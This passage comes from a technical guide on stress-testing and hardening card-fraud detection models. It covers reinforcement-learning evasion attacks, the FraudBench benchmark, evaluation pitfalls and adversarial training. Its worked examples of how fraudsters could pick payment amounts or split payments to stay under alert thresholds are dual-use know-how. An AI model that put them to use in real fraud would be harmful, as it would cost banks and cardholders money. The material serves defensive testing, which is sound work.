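If V is 0.4 and the payment passes, G is 0.6, and similar payments become more likely. If the bank declines it, G is −0.4, and they become less likely. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − κ and 1 + κ. With κ at 0.2, a common setting, the program gains nothing by making an action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update, so a single lucky payment can't change the whole strategy.

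This reward leaves out the amount of money. Suppose a thief's cards are divided equally among accounts with means of €100, €200 and €500, and the toy detector scores each attempt as a second payment to a new payee. Payments just under €414 pass on every card. Payments just under €644 pass on only two thirds of the cards but yield more on average, about €430 per attempt. A program rewarded only for approvals would still choose €414 over €644, and it would get the same reward for payments of €1. A bank that runs this test should use the amount stolen as the reward.

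### Results against two detectors

Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack against a random forest and a neural network, using simulated card payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook's generator. They paired each model with a rule that rejects any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of training values. The table shows the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. The last column shows the best result from the mimicry attack described earlier, which imitates genuine payments.

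| Target | Features the attacker can't see or set | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | Customer aggregates | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | Terminal aggregates | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | Both | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Neural network | None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
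| Neural network | Customer aggregates | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | Terminal aggregates | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | Both | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The rows with both kinds of aggregate hidden come closest to an ordinary card thief's situation. In those rows, the attack almost always got past the neural network, but it hardly improved on imitation against the random forest. The forest already missed 18% of unaltered frauds, and thousands of attempts added only about ten percentage points.

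These averages include the early failures, so they understate how good the attacker becomes. When the attacker could control every feature, it got about 45 payments past the random forest in the first 300 attempts, 370 in the first 1,000 and 3,000 in the first 4,000. Its success rate was about 46% between attempts 301 and 1,000, and 88% after that, slightly better than imitation.

More control sometimes made the attack less effective, because it gave the program more to learn. An attacker who sets every feature must at first guess all their values, including aggregates that would have had ordinary values if left alone. The rule against extreme values also has more chances to reject a guess.

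Lunghi and colleagues conclude that random forests are more robust than neural networks. This may be because changing the amount affects only the trees that use it, while trees that rely on the card's history still produce the same output. But a bank shouldn't choose a model on this result alone, because random forests did worse than a neural network in Kantchelian and colleagues' white-box tests. However, an attacker who learns only from approvals may never find the small changes that evaded the forests in those tests.

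The forest also did worse on *creditcard*. With half the features unknown, the attack succeeded 76% of the time over the first 300 attempts and 89% over 4,000. With a quarter fixed and half unknown, these figures fell to 46% and 64%. On two artificial datasets where frauds were easy to tell from genuine payments, the attack almost never got past the forest when it controlled only a quarter of the features.

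### What is left after 50 or 300 attempts

Few thieves have 4,000 cards, so the table shows how many payments would be expected to pass in 300 attempts and in 50. The figures for 300 come from the success rates that Lunghi and colleagues report. They report nothing for 50, so those figures are upper limits based on the average over the first 300 attempts. If the attacker's success rate doesn't fall with practice, the average over the first 50 can't be higher than that.

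| Target and hidden aggregates | Learning, 50 attempts | Imitation, 50 attempts | Learning, 300 attempts | Imitation, 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, none hidden | at most 8 | 43 | 45 | 258 |
| Random forest, both hidden | at most 12 | 13 | 72 | 78 |
| Neural network, none hidden | at most 36 | 45 | 216 | 270 |
| Neural network, both hidden | at most 40 | 17 | 240 | 99 |

A limit of 300 attempts removes most of the attack's success against the random forest when every feature is controllable, but leaves most of the danger to the neural network. At 50 attempts, learning does no better than imitation in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it might do much better or achieve very little, because 40 is only an upper limit and all 60 failures could have come early.

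Imitation requires a sample of genuine transactions, which many thieves lack. A sample of 1,000, with no fraud labels, worked about as well as the full training set. An attacker who had such a sample could start by imitating genuine payments and then learn from the bank's approvals and declines. That combination would probably be the best test when the attacker has few attempts, since it avoids most of the early guessing.

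The number of cards lost depends on whether a card can be reused after an approval. Against the neural network with both aggregates hidden, the bank would decline only about 120 of the 4,000 attempts, half of them in the first 300. If thieves lost cards only through declines, about 120 cards would be enough for all 4,000 attempts. But the experiment uses new card details for every attempt, so it doesn't show what happens when someone makes 30 payments on one card. The experiment's unknown features don't change with the attacker's own payments, whereas in the toy detector each payment raises c and lowers the next limit.

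Fifty attempts can still be enough if the attacker has few choices. Suppose the thief whose cards come equally from accounts with means of €100, €200 and €500 has 50 cards, makes one payment on each, and considers only three amounts, just under €414, €644 and €967. Trying each amount on five cards and then using the best one on the other 35 would earn about €20,900 on average, provided the trials identify the right amount. A thief who already knew the best amount would earn about €21,500. FRAUD-RLA needs many attempts in large part because it starts with no information about what a normal payment looks like, whereas an experienced fraudster already has some.

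### How realistic the experiment is

Lunghi and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half the transactions were frauds. They say this doesn't directly affect the attack, but it does affect the detector. On the simulated payments, the random forest had a recall of 82% and a precision of 95%, so it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At the fraud rate in *creditcard*, only about 3% of its alerts would be frauds. A bank that can review only a few alerts would have to raise the threshold and let more frauds through, so the attack may succeed more often against such a bank than the published rates suggest.

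Most of the other simplifications help the attacker. The program learns the result of each attempt immediately, without the delays described earlier, and only the detector can decline a payment. The detector also stays fixed throughout the experiment. At 100 attempts a day, 4,000 attempts would take 40 days, and a bank that retrains daily would change its model 40 times in that period.

The *creditcard* results are the hardest to apply to real payments. The features are anonymised, so Lunghi and colleagues assigned them at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups. The results therefore show how the attack weakens as the attacker controls fewer features, but not what a fraudster could enter on a payment form. The simulated payments are a better guide because it is still clear what their aggregates measure.

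Lunghi and colleagues say that the attack is no immediate threat to any real system. It doesn't handle categorical fields or limits on how often a thief can pay, and they name categorical fields and delayed feedback as future work. But they used the same settings for every dataset and target, and an attacker who tuned them might learn faster.

A bank could remove many of these simplifications in its own test. It could recompute the aggregates after each payment, delay the results by a realistic amount of time, and stop when the simulated thief runs out of cards. Running the test several times would show how much the outcome depends on luck, which matters a lot with only 50 attempts.

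*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, but a substitute model supplies the rewards, so the attacker loses nothing by making mistakes during training. Success still depends on how closely the substitute matches the real detector. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) aims to use as few queries as possible because online services charge for them. Its attacker sees the scores for every class and limits the size of the change to an image, so the method doesn't address the hidden features and yes-or-no answers that a card thief has to work with.

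### Looking for the most likely failure

A tester can also use reinforcement learning to find how ordinary fraudsters would be most likely to succeed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment*, El-Awady (2021) tested a simplified card fraud detector that combined business rules with a linear regression classifier trained on past payments. A reinforcement learning program simulated a potential fraudster and searched for the most likely sequence of events ending in a successful fraud. El-Awady then related that sequence to the classifier's limits and discussed rules that could be added to prevent it.

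*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the general method. The program chooses actions in a simulator, which reports how likely they were and whether the system failed. The goal is to

maximise log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T), subject to the system failing

where p(a₁) is the probability of the first action and each later term is the probability of the next action, given what has already happened.

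Suppose the toy detector has just stopped the €1,000 payment. The bank estimates that 30% of fraudsters would then try €600, and that half of those who succeed would try another €400 at a different shop. The detector would pass both payments, and the probability of this sequence is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A fraudster could also get the full €1,000 through in one payment with an account whose mean is €600, but perhaps only 2% of stolen cards belong to such accounts. The search would therefore report the split payment first, and the bank could respond with a rule that caps the total paid to new payees in a day.

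The result depends heavily on these probabilities, which the bank has to supply. It can estimate some of them from confirmed frauds by counting how often fraudsters took each action after a decline. But a fraudster who finds a profitable method will use it more often than past records show. A sequence that is rare in the records but earns a lot of money is therefore worth a separate search, with money as the reward.

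## Measuring robustness and avoiding misleading results

Two testers can run the same attack on the same detector and reach opposite conclusions, because one discards impossible records at the end and the other never lets the attack create them. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much this choice matters. (Another benchmark with the same name, *Stress-Testing Policy-Grounded Banking Agents Against Adaptive Fraud* (2026), tests AI agents that serve bank customers.)

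FraudBench covers *creditcard*, IEEE-CIS, the simulated Sparkov payments and the Lending Club loans. It includes three kinds of model: a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of those two and a logistic regression. The researchers ran attacks in up to four versions, keeping the trained model, the data and the limit on changes the same:

- In the unconstrained version, the attack can produce any record within the limit.
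- In the filtered version, the researchers run the same attack and then discard every record that breaks a rule.
- In the projected version, the attack repairs the record after each step.
- In the masked version, the attack also leaves alone every feature that the mutability mask freezes.

### What to count

Robust PR-AUC is PR-AUC calculated on the attacked records. A feasible success is an attacked record that obeys every rule and changes the model's answer. The filtered success rate is the number of feasible successes divided by the total number of changed answers, including those on impossible records.

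Suppose a test has ten payments, three of them frauds. Before the attack, the frauds have the highest, second-highest and fourth-highest scores, and the top five payments raise alerts. A common way to calculate PR-AUC is to average the precision at each fraud's place in the ranking:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.92

The attack pushes the frauds down to third, sixth and ninth place. With the same threshold, only the one in third place still raises an alert. Robust PR-AUC is

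(1/3 + 2/6 + 3/9) / 3 ≈ 0.33

Two fraudulent transactions now evade the detector. If the one ranked ninth uses a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, it is infeasible, so the test has one feasible success and a filtered success rate of 1/2.

Each measure can be misleading on its own. The robust PR-AUC of 0.33 includes the impossible card. The filtered success rate would be 100% for an attack that succeeded only once, if that record was valid. The number of feasible successes depends on the size of the test, so it should be reported with the number of attempts.

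Zeng and colleagues count a change in the detector's decision in either direction as a successful attack, even when a genuine payment starts to raise an alert. A fraudster gains nothing from that, so a bank should count only the frauds that pass.

### Why the mask had opposite effects on two datasets

The table shows the neural network's results under CAPGD, averaged over three runs. Before the attack, its PR-AUC was 0.308 on the loan data and 0.433 on IEEE-CIS.

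| Dataset | Version | Robust PR-AUC | Feasible successes | Filtered success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| Loans | Filtered | 0.306 | 3.7 | 100% |
| Loans | Projected | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| Loans | Masked | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0 | 0% |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.433 | 0 | none to count |
| IEEE-CIS | Projected | 0.079 | 93.7 | 47.4% |
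| IEEE-CIS | Masked | 0.412 | 4.3 | 100% |

On the loan data, the unconstrained attack changed the instalment without following the formula that determines it, so almost every altered record was impossible and was filtered out. An attack that recalculated the instalment after each step found over 2,000 valid ways to change the network's answer. The filtered results from the first attack alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network was nearly immune.

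The mask raised the number of feasible successes even though it limits which fields the attacker can change. Dividing the feasible successes by the filtered success rate shows that the attack changed about 2,830 answers with or without the mask, but without it, about a quarter of those records were impossible. The repair step fixed the instalment but probably not violations of other rules, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The mask freezes fields that come from a credit bureau, so the attack could no longer break those rules, but it could still change the network's answers through fields that the borrower fills in, such as income and loan amount.

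On IEEE-CIS, the same division gives about 198 changed answers without the mask and 4.3 with it. Robust PR-AUC also returned almost to its level before the attack. The network apparently relied mostly on features that the mask froze, so the attacker could change little that affected its output.

The 4.3 figure for IEEE-CIS doesn't show that it is a safe case, because FraudBench's limit of 0.1 probably rules out any change of category, including easy ones such as a different email domain. A bank that looked only at this figure might therefore miss some of the easiest changes a fraudster can make.

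The Sparkov results show that a drop in PR-AUC can greatly overstate how well an attack works. The unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, no better than a random ranking, but produced no feasible successes. With the mask and repairs, PR-AUC was 0.501 and there were 13 feasible successes.

### How filtering reversed a ranking

Zeng and colleagues compared the three kinds of model under Square Attack. These are the robust PR-AUC figures on IEEE-CIS:

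| Model | Unconstrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

The neural network is the most robust model in one column and the least robust in the other. On the loan data, XGBoost did best without constraints and the ensemble did best after filtering.

The filtered column probably measures performance under almost no attack. Under CAPGD, none of the altered IEEE-CIS records was valid, yet the filtered PR-AUC was 0.433, the same as before the attack. Removing every record would have left nothing to score, so the software seems to have restored the originals. In the ten-payment example, restoring the impossible fraud to first place would raise PR-AUC from 0.33 to 0.64, even though the attacker's valid fraud still passes.

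The reversal therefore mostly reflects the difference between an attack that includes impossible records and almost no attack. Zeng and colleagues warn against reading the filtered figure as a measure of robustness. They didn't run Square Attack with the rules built in, so a bank can't use either column to choose a model.

Even within the unconstrained column, which model looks better depends on the measure. Square Attack changed 109 of XGBoost's answers and 192 of the neural network's. XGBoost looks better by that count but worse by PR-AUC. The two measures can disagree because PR-AUC depends on the whole ranking of transactions, while an answer changes only when a score crosses the threshold.

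FraudBench has other weaknesses. It uses only three runs, which is few for *creditcard*, where the network's PR-AUC under CAPGD was 0.598 ± 0.262. The attack lowered PR-AUC by 0.085, much less than the variation between runs. The benchmark limits how much an attack can change the processed features, not what those changes would cost, and it has no monetary measure. It also splits each dataset at random, ignoring time. These problems affect the size of the results more than the main finding, which depends on comparing versions of an attack on the same trained network.

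### How unsuitable attacks can raise a robustness score

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar problem in a network intrusion detector, which they trained on four features using CatBoost, another library for boosted trees. They attacked 1,000 records with several methods, first using the methods in their original form and then adding rules for valid values.

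The original HopSkipJump changed the model's answer on 81.8% of the records, but it treated categories as ordinary numbers, and some columns that should contain only 0 or 1 reached 247,739. When Silva and colleagues applied the rules once, after the attack had finished, by rounding values that should be whole numbers and keeping one value per category, it changed 42.9% of the answers. An attack that followed the rules at every step might do better, as one did on FraudBench's loans.

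Their software, AURORA, reduces the weight of successes that lie too far from the original record. This cut the 81.8% to 0.12% and left the 42.9% unchanged. It then combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most robust:

| Attacks used | Average over all attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to tabular data | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions | 83 | 73 |

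A tester who used only the original versions would rate the model as robust, because the software counts almost none of their successes. The score of 13 comes from A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data. It changed 89.2% of the answers in less than a fifth of a second, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes to change about half as many.

The average of 65 also overstates the detector's robustness. It includes ZOO, which failed on every record, probably because it couldn't estimate a slope for a tree-based model. A real attacker would use A2PM instead, so a report should give the result for the strongest attack first and list the others separately.

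The study covers one model and one dataset. Its rules check only the format of each field, so some of the "valid" records may describe network traffic that nobody could produce. In that case, the figure of 13 understates the model's robustness.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

Testing with only one attack can badly overestimate a detector's robustness. In FraudBench, XGBoost's PR-AUC on *creditcard* was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, so a tester who ran only Square Attack would have seen no sign of the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zeng and colleagues don't state whether both attacks had the same limit on changes, and HopSkipJump normally has none. The two attacks gave similar results on IEEE-CIS and the loan data.

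The usual sign of a faulty attack is that it changes almost none of the model's predictions. Square Attack changed fewer than one of XGBoost's predictions per run, on average, on *creditcard*. When an attack has so little effect on an undefended model, the tester should suspect the attack first. Cartella and colleagues got poor results at first because their attack software used the wrong threshold.

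Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack, one that the tester redesigns with knowledge of that defence. Suppose earlier attacks on the toy detector ended with payments between €600 and €644, and the bank adds a rule that blocks payments to new payees in that range. If the tester only resubmits the old payments, the evasion rate falls from 100% to 0%, but a fraudster who learns of the rule can avoid it by paying €599.

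A large improvement from a small change to the system is suspicious if the attack stayed the same. A defended model that resists white-box attacks but not black-box ones is also suspicious, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, and the defence may only be hiding the gradient.

Published research gives a tester few examples to follow. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, all measured how often the attack succeeded, but only 19 tested it against any defence, and 15 of those tried just one. Only 15 studies checked whether attacks transferred to another model. Forty-four studies checked feasibility, though only 28 considered how features depend on one another.

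### Test data that flatter the detector

Splitting transactions randomly into training and test sets mixes past and future. The detector trains on some later frauds and is then tested on others of the same kind, which is easier than detecting future frauds from past data alone, as it must in deployment. In a robustness test, the training data may also include an evasion technique that would have appeared too late for the detector to train on.

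*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared the area under the ROC curve for random and time-ordered splits. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random splits gave scores that were 0.023 higher on average. On card fraud, the difference was 0.013 with the full dataset of about 284,000 transactions and 0.12 with a sample of 20,000. The 0.12 figure is unreliable because, at the full dataset's fraud rate, the sample would contain only about 35 frauds. From its size, the full dataset appears to be *creditcard*, which covers two days of payments. If so, 0.013 may be too low for a bank, because two days of data can't show how fraud changes over months.

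Longer periods can make a much larger difference. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a random forest's average precision fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on a later test period. Part of the fall probably came from a lower share of illicit transactions, which reduces average precision even if the model is equally good. But the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that share, also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853.

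Information may have leaked between the training and test data if a test report gives a score well above what the detector achieves in live use, or if it gives no dates. Including dates doesn't rule out leakage. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on detecting intrusions in industrial control systems, warns that information can still leak through time windows that overlap the split or settings chosen on the test data. Banks have a similar problem when frauds on one stolen card fall on both sides of the split.

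Oversampling can cause a more obvious leak. Because frauds are rare, researchers often create artificial ones by blending similar real frauds. If they do this before splitting the data, the test set contains close copies of frauds in the training set. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, deliberately made mistakes of this kind with *creditcard*, and a very simple neural network reached a recall of 99.9%. They suspected the same fault in many published studies. Readers can often spot this leak by counting the frauds in the test set. A test set made from 30% of *creditcard* should contain about 148, so one with tens of thousands must include artificial frauds.

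Testers can't judge whether altered records are feasible when the features are anonymised. A perfect feasibility score with no list of rules means that the tester didn't check feasibility. FraudBench, for example, has no business rules for the anonymised *creditcard* dataset, so it reports 100% of the altered records as feasible, and filtering out infeasible records changes nothing.

### Scores that hide the damage

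Accuracy hardly changes under attack when frauds are rare. FraudBench's projected attack changed about 198 of roughly 11,800 predictions on an IEEE-CIS test set, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1.7 percentage points, but PR-AUC fell by over 80%.

The choice among sensible measures can decide which model looks better. Roth compared a logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets, using six common measures, and found that on 31% of the datasets the better model depended on the measure. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner. Choosing the best of several random seeds has a similar effect. Roth found that seed selection mattered little on datasets with at least 5,000 records, but fraud data may need far more because so few of the records are frauds.

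Resetting the threshold after an attack can completely hide the attack's effect on recall. In the example with ten payments, a tester could lower the threshold until all three frauds raised alerts again and report 100% recall, but the detector would then flag nine of the ten payments. Two signs of this problem are recall that stays steady while the number of alerts rises, and a results table that uses a different threshold for each row.

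*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats setting a threshold on the final test data as a form of data snooping, since a deployed detector wouldn't have that information. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), the researchers instead set the threshold to give a fixed false alarm rate on validation data and kept it for the later test periods. A bank that adjusts its live threshold each day to fill the alert budget can also adjust it daily in a test, provided it uses only the scores and not the labels.

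Finally, an evasion rate alone doesn't show how much money a bank would lose. Among the 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one that measured success by the money a bank lost. Carminati and colleagues reported the money stolen, which is a better measure for a bank to use.

### A minimum results table

The table below uses invented numbers to show the smallest set of results that would let a reader notice most of these faults. The test uses 200 frauds from the month after the training data ends. Before any attack, the detector catches 120 of them, worth €500 each, and misses 80, worth €20,000 in total. The tester fixes the threshold in advance, alters only the 120 frauds the detector caught, and counts any impossible record as caught.

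The text above the table should give the dates of the training and test data, the mutability mask, the source of the rules and the number of runs. If the system has a defense, the text should also describe how the tester adapted the attack to it.

| | No attack | Simple changes | 20 queries per fraud | Full access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 200 | 120 | 96 | 78 | 30 |
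| Genuine payments flagged | 380 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Precision of alerts | 24% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| PR-AUC | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Frauds that changed the model's answer, valid or not | – | 24 | 45 | 100 |
| Feasible successes, out of 120 | – | 24 | 42 | 90 |
| Filtered success rate | – | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Evasion rate, with 95% interval | – | 20% (14–28%) | 35% (27–44%) | 75% (67–82%) |
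| Average amount of a successful fraud | – | €250 | €300 | €400 |
| Total money that passes undetected | €20,000 | €26,000 | €32,600 | €56,000 |

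## Hardening the detector and the checks around it

In the invented results above, an attacker with full access to the model gets €56,000 past the detector, compared with €20,000 before any attack. A bank that finds a gap like this can retrain the model to resist the attack or change the rules and identity checks around the model. Either change can inconvenience honest customers, so the bank has to test each defence on ordinary payments as well as under attack.

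### Training on attacked frauds

Researchers usually write adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: Σ max L(s_θ(φ(x′, h)), y), where x′ is in F(x, h) and c(x, x′) ≤ b

The sum runs over the training payments, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the feasible change, within a budget b, that makes the model most wrong. The bank solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst change.

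In practice, the training program attacks the current model, adds the altered frauds to the training data with the label "fraud", updates the model and attacks again. It has to repeat the attack because the attacker's best change depends on the model, and is usually different once the model flags the first batch.

The inner search takes most of the training time. The search that Kireev and colleagues use to test models needs thousands of predictions per record, which is too slow for training, so there they let the attacker make partial changes at a proportional price. If changing the card type costs $20, the attacker can change it halfway for $10. No such card exists, but a gradient attack can search these in-between values quickly, and the search covers every real change within the budget. The model therefore trains against a stronger attacker than any real one, which may partly explain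 why it lost so much accuracy with a $30 budget.

### Feedzai's version for boosted trees

Boosted trees have no gradients, and many of their inputs depend on earlier payments. Melo, Bravo and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud detection firm.

Their attack alters the raw payment and then works out how the features change. Some updates can be calculated exactly: if a card has spent €1,200 in the past hour, including a €100 payment, cutting that payment to €50 lowers the total to €1,150. Moving a payment to another time is harder, because different payments then fall within each time window. For large groups, such as all payments to a busy shop, the system looks up the feature's average value at the new hour. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, a regression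 model predicts the new values. The researchers dropped the features that these models estimated badly, which didn't significantly reduce the detector's performance.

They gave each change a cost in points, based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
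| New card with the same attributes | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The data covered about 34 million online payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The researchers trained the model on the first ten weeks, tuned it on the next four and tested it on the last six. At each step, the attack tried changes to every field and kept the change that helped most. To harden the model, the researchers attacked 5% of the training frauds, added more trees, and repeated both steps until performance on attacked validation data stopped improving.

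The main measure was the area under the ROC curve up to a false alarm rate of 1%. Adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% under moderately large attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than random guessing, while the hardened models remained effective.

Without any attack, the hardened models did 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one, which caught 58% of frauds at a false alarm rate of 1%. If the share of frauds caught fell in proportion, a hardened model would catch 54% to 56%. The bank would miss these additional frauds whether or not anybody attacked. During tuning, the researchers had seen a loss of only about 1%, so a bank should measure the loss on later payments rather than on validation data.

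Training against larger attacks didn't always produce a more robust model. A limit of 65 points worked about as well as one of 82, partly because both allow the same kinds of change. Models trained with a limit of 30 points did best against small attacks.

The test attacks used the same list of changes as the training attacks and altered one payment at a time. The results therefore don't show how the models would perform against other kinds of changes, or against a fraudster who splits the money across several payments.

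### What the defences in FraudBench achieved

Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with two simpler defences. One clips any numerical input that lies more than three standard deviations from the average. The other replaces the neural network with the ensemble described earlier. The table shows robust PR-AUC under an attack that had to follow the rules and the mutability mask on every dataset except *creditcard*.

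| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *creditcard* | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

On the loan data, the attack pushed the undefended network's score well below 0.20, which is about what a random ranking would score because a fifth of the loans are bad. Adversarial training tripled the score, but this only brought it back to about where it was before the attack (0.308), which wasn't very good. The gain on IEEE-CIS is about as large as the variation between runs, and the *creditcard* scores vary too much to rank the defences.

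On both the loan data and IEEE-CIS, the hardened network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did when it wasn't attacked. Adversarial training may have improved the network generally, or the attack may have been too weak. Zeng and colleagues used CAPGD, a gradient attack, for both training and testing. A bank should try a different kind of attack, such as the evolutionary search MOEVA, before trusting a result like this.

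Clipping didn't help on any dataset, which isn't surprising because the attack could move each input by only 0.1 standard deviations and rarely needed extreme values. Clipping may also have removed useful information, since a very large payment is a good reason for suspicion. That could explain why it made the network so much worse on Sparkov.

The ensemble's 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is slightly worse than a random ranking. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a different model rather than as a defence for the network, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. But it shows that combining models doesn't automatically make them harder to evade.

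Some claims about adversarial training call for caution. *Graph—Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (Komarov, 2026) reports that its detector keeps 89.2% accuracy under a strong one-step gradient attack. But only 4.8% of the transactions in its main dataset are frauds, so a program that passed every transaction would be 95.2% accurate. The paper is also inconsistent about how adversarial training affects accuracy without an attack. According to the text, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but the results table shows a gain of 0.8 points.

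### Trees that allow for an attacker

Another approach is to change how the trees choose their thresholds. Suppose three genuine payments of €150, €520 and €590 and three frauds of €610, €640 and €900 reach the same branch of a tree. Ordinary training picks a threshold of €600, which separates them perfectly. If a fraudster can easily cut an amount by €50, the two smaller frauds get under the threshold, and only four of the six payments are classified correctly. A threshold of €555 wrongly flags the €590 payment, but none of the frauds can get under it, so it classifies five of the six correctly with or without an attack.

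*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a general training method based on this idea, for single trees and for XGBoost. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) improved on it. For each possible threshold, its program finds the training records that an attacker could move across the threshold and puts each one on whichever side makes the split look worse. It then chooses the threshold that does best with the records placed this way.

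They measured robustness by the smallest change that evades the model, where the size of a change is the largest shift in any one feature. On four benchmark datasets, evading their boosted trees took changes 2.78 times as large as for ordinary boosted trees, and 1.25 times as large as for boosted trees trained with the earlier robust method. For random forests, the ratios were 3.52 and 1.7.

They then adapted the method to account for the attacker's costs and tested it on spam links on Twitter. A spammer can register a new domain name for less than it costs to rent a new server, and some features are easier to raise than to lower. The researchers sorted the cost of raising and lowering each feature into four levels, and let the simulated attacker make larger changes where the cost was lower. They trained 19 models this way, and the best raised the cost of evasion 10.6 times. Allowing larger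 changes usually lowered accuracy and caused more false alarms, but didn't always make the model more robust. The 10.6 figure also depends on the costs the researchers assumed.

A bank could use the same method with its own estimates of how hard each feature is for a fraudster to change. For example, a fraudster can easily raise the number of payments in the last 24 hours but has to wait to lower it, so the training program should allow a large increase and only a small decrease.

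Hardening a model against one kind of change can weaken it against another. Chen and colleagues point out that this happened when Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on millions of altered examples. The trees became harder to evade by changing a few features, but easier to evade by making small changes to many.

### Guarantees for some kinds of change

A bank can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks with a monotonic constraint, which prevents the score from falling as a particular feature rises. Inigo Incer and colleagues used such constraints for malware detection in 2018. A malware author can easily add unneeded code libraries to a program but can't easily remove the ones it uses. If adding libraries can never lower the score, it won't help the malware evade the detector.

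With this guarantee, the model can no longer treat a higher value of that feature as a sign of innocence. The bank also has to check the guarantee against what a fraudster actually does. The toy detector's score always rises with c, the number of payments in 24 hours, but a second payment to the same payee can still get a lower score because the payee no longer counts as new.

The exact solver described earlier can give guarantees for individual frauds. It takes up to an hour per record, which is too slow for adversarial training, but a bank could use it to check a finished model on a sample of frauds.

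A faster method adds up the lowest score that each tree could give:

lowest total score ≥ lowest score from tree 1 + lowest score from tree 2 + …

The two small trees from the section on white-box attacks raise an alert when their scores total 0 or more. If the fraudster can't wait and won't accept less than €300, the lowest score from each tree is 1, so the total is at least 2 and the bank is certain to get an alert. When the lowest scores add up to a negative number, the detector may still catch every payment the fraudster could make, because the trees may give their lowest scores to different payments. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) builds such guarantees into training.

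### Inputs that the attacker can't change

The most effective protection in FraudBench came from the data rather than from a defence, because the mutability mask on IEEE-CIS left the attacker with almost nothing useful to change.

A bank can deliberately look for features that an attacker can't change, or can push in only one direction. An example is S, the total that an account has paid in the past 24 hours, including the current payment. A fraudster can raise S by paying, but can lower it only by waiting. Adding it to the toy detector gives

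z = −6 + 0.002A + 0.5(A/M) + 0.8c + 1.5n + 0.003S

Suppose again that M is €200 and the customer has already made one negligible payment that day. The fraudster's next payment to a new payee can be at most about €387, because S now counts the same money again, and the one after that at most about €125. A third would raise an alert at any amount, so the undetected loss falls from about €1,511 to €512.

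This improvement also causes some false alerts for honest customers. If the customer makes a genuine payment of €400 to a new payee as the second payment of the day, the original detector scores it −1.1 and lets it pass, while the new one scores it 0.1 and raises an alert.

The table compares this with some alternatives. The middle columns show the most a fraudster could take in a day without an alert, by paying either a new payee each time or the same one repeatedly.

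| Change to the toy detector | New payee each time | Same payee | Genuine €400 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,511 | €2,867 | passes |
| Add 0.002S | €638 | €1,028 | passes |
| Add 0.003S | €512 | €801 | flagged |
| Add 0.003S and treat a payee as new all day | €512 | €512 | flagged |
| Keep the model but limit the day's total to new payees to €644 | €644 | €644 | passes |

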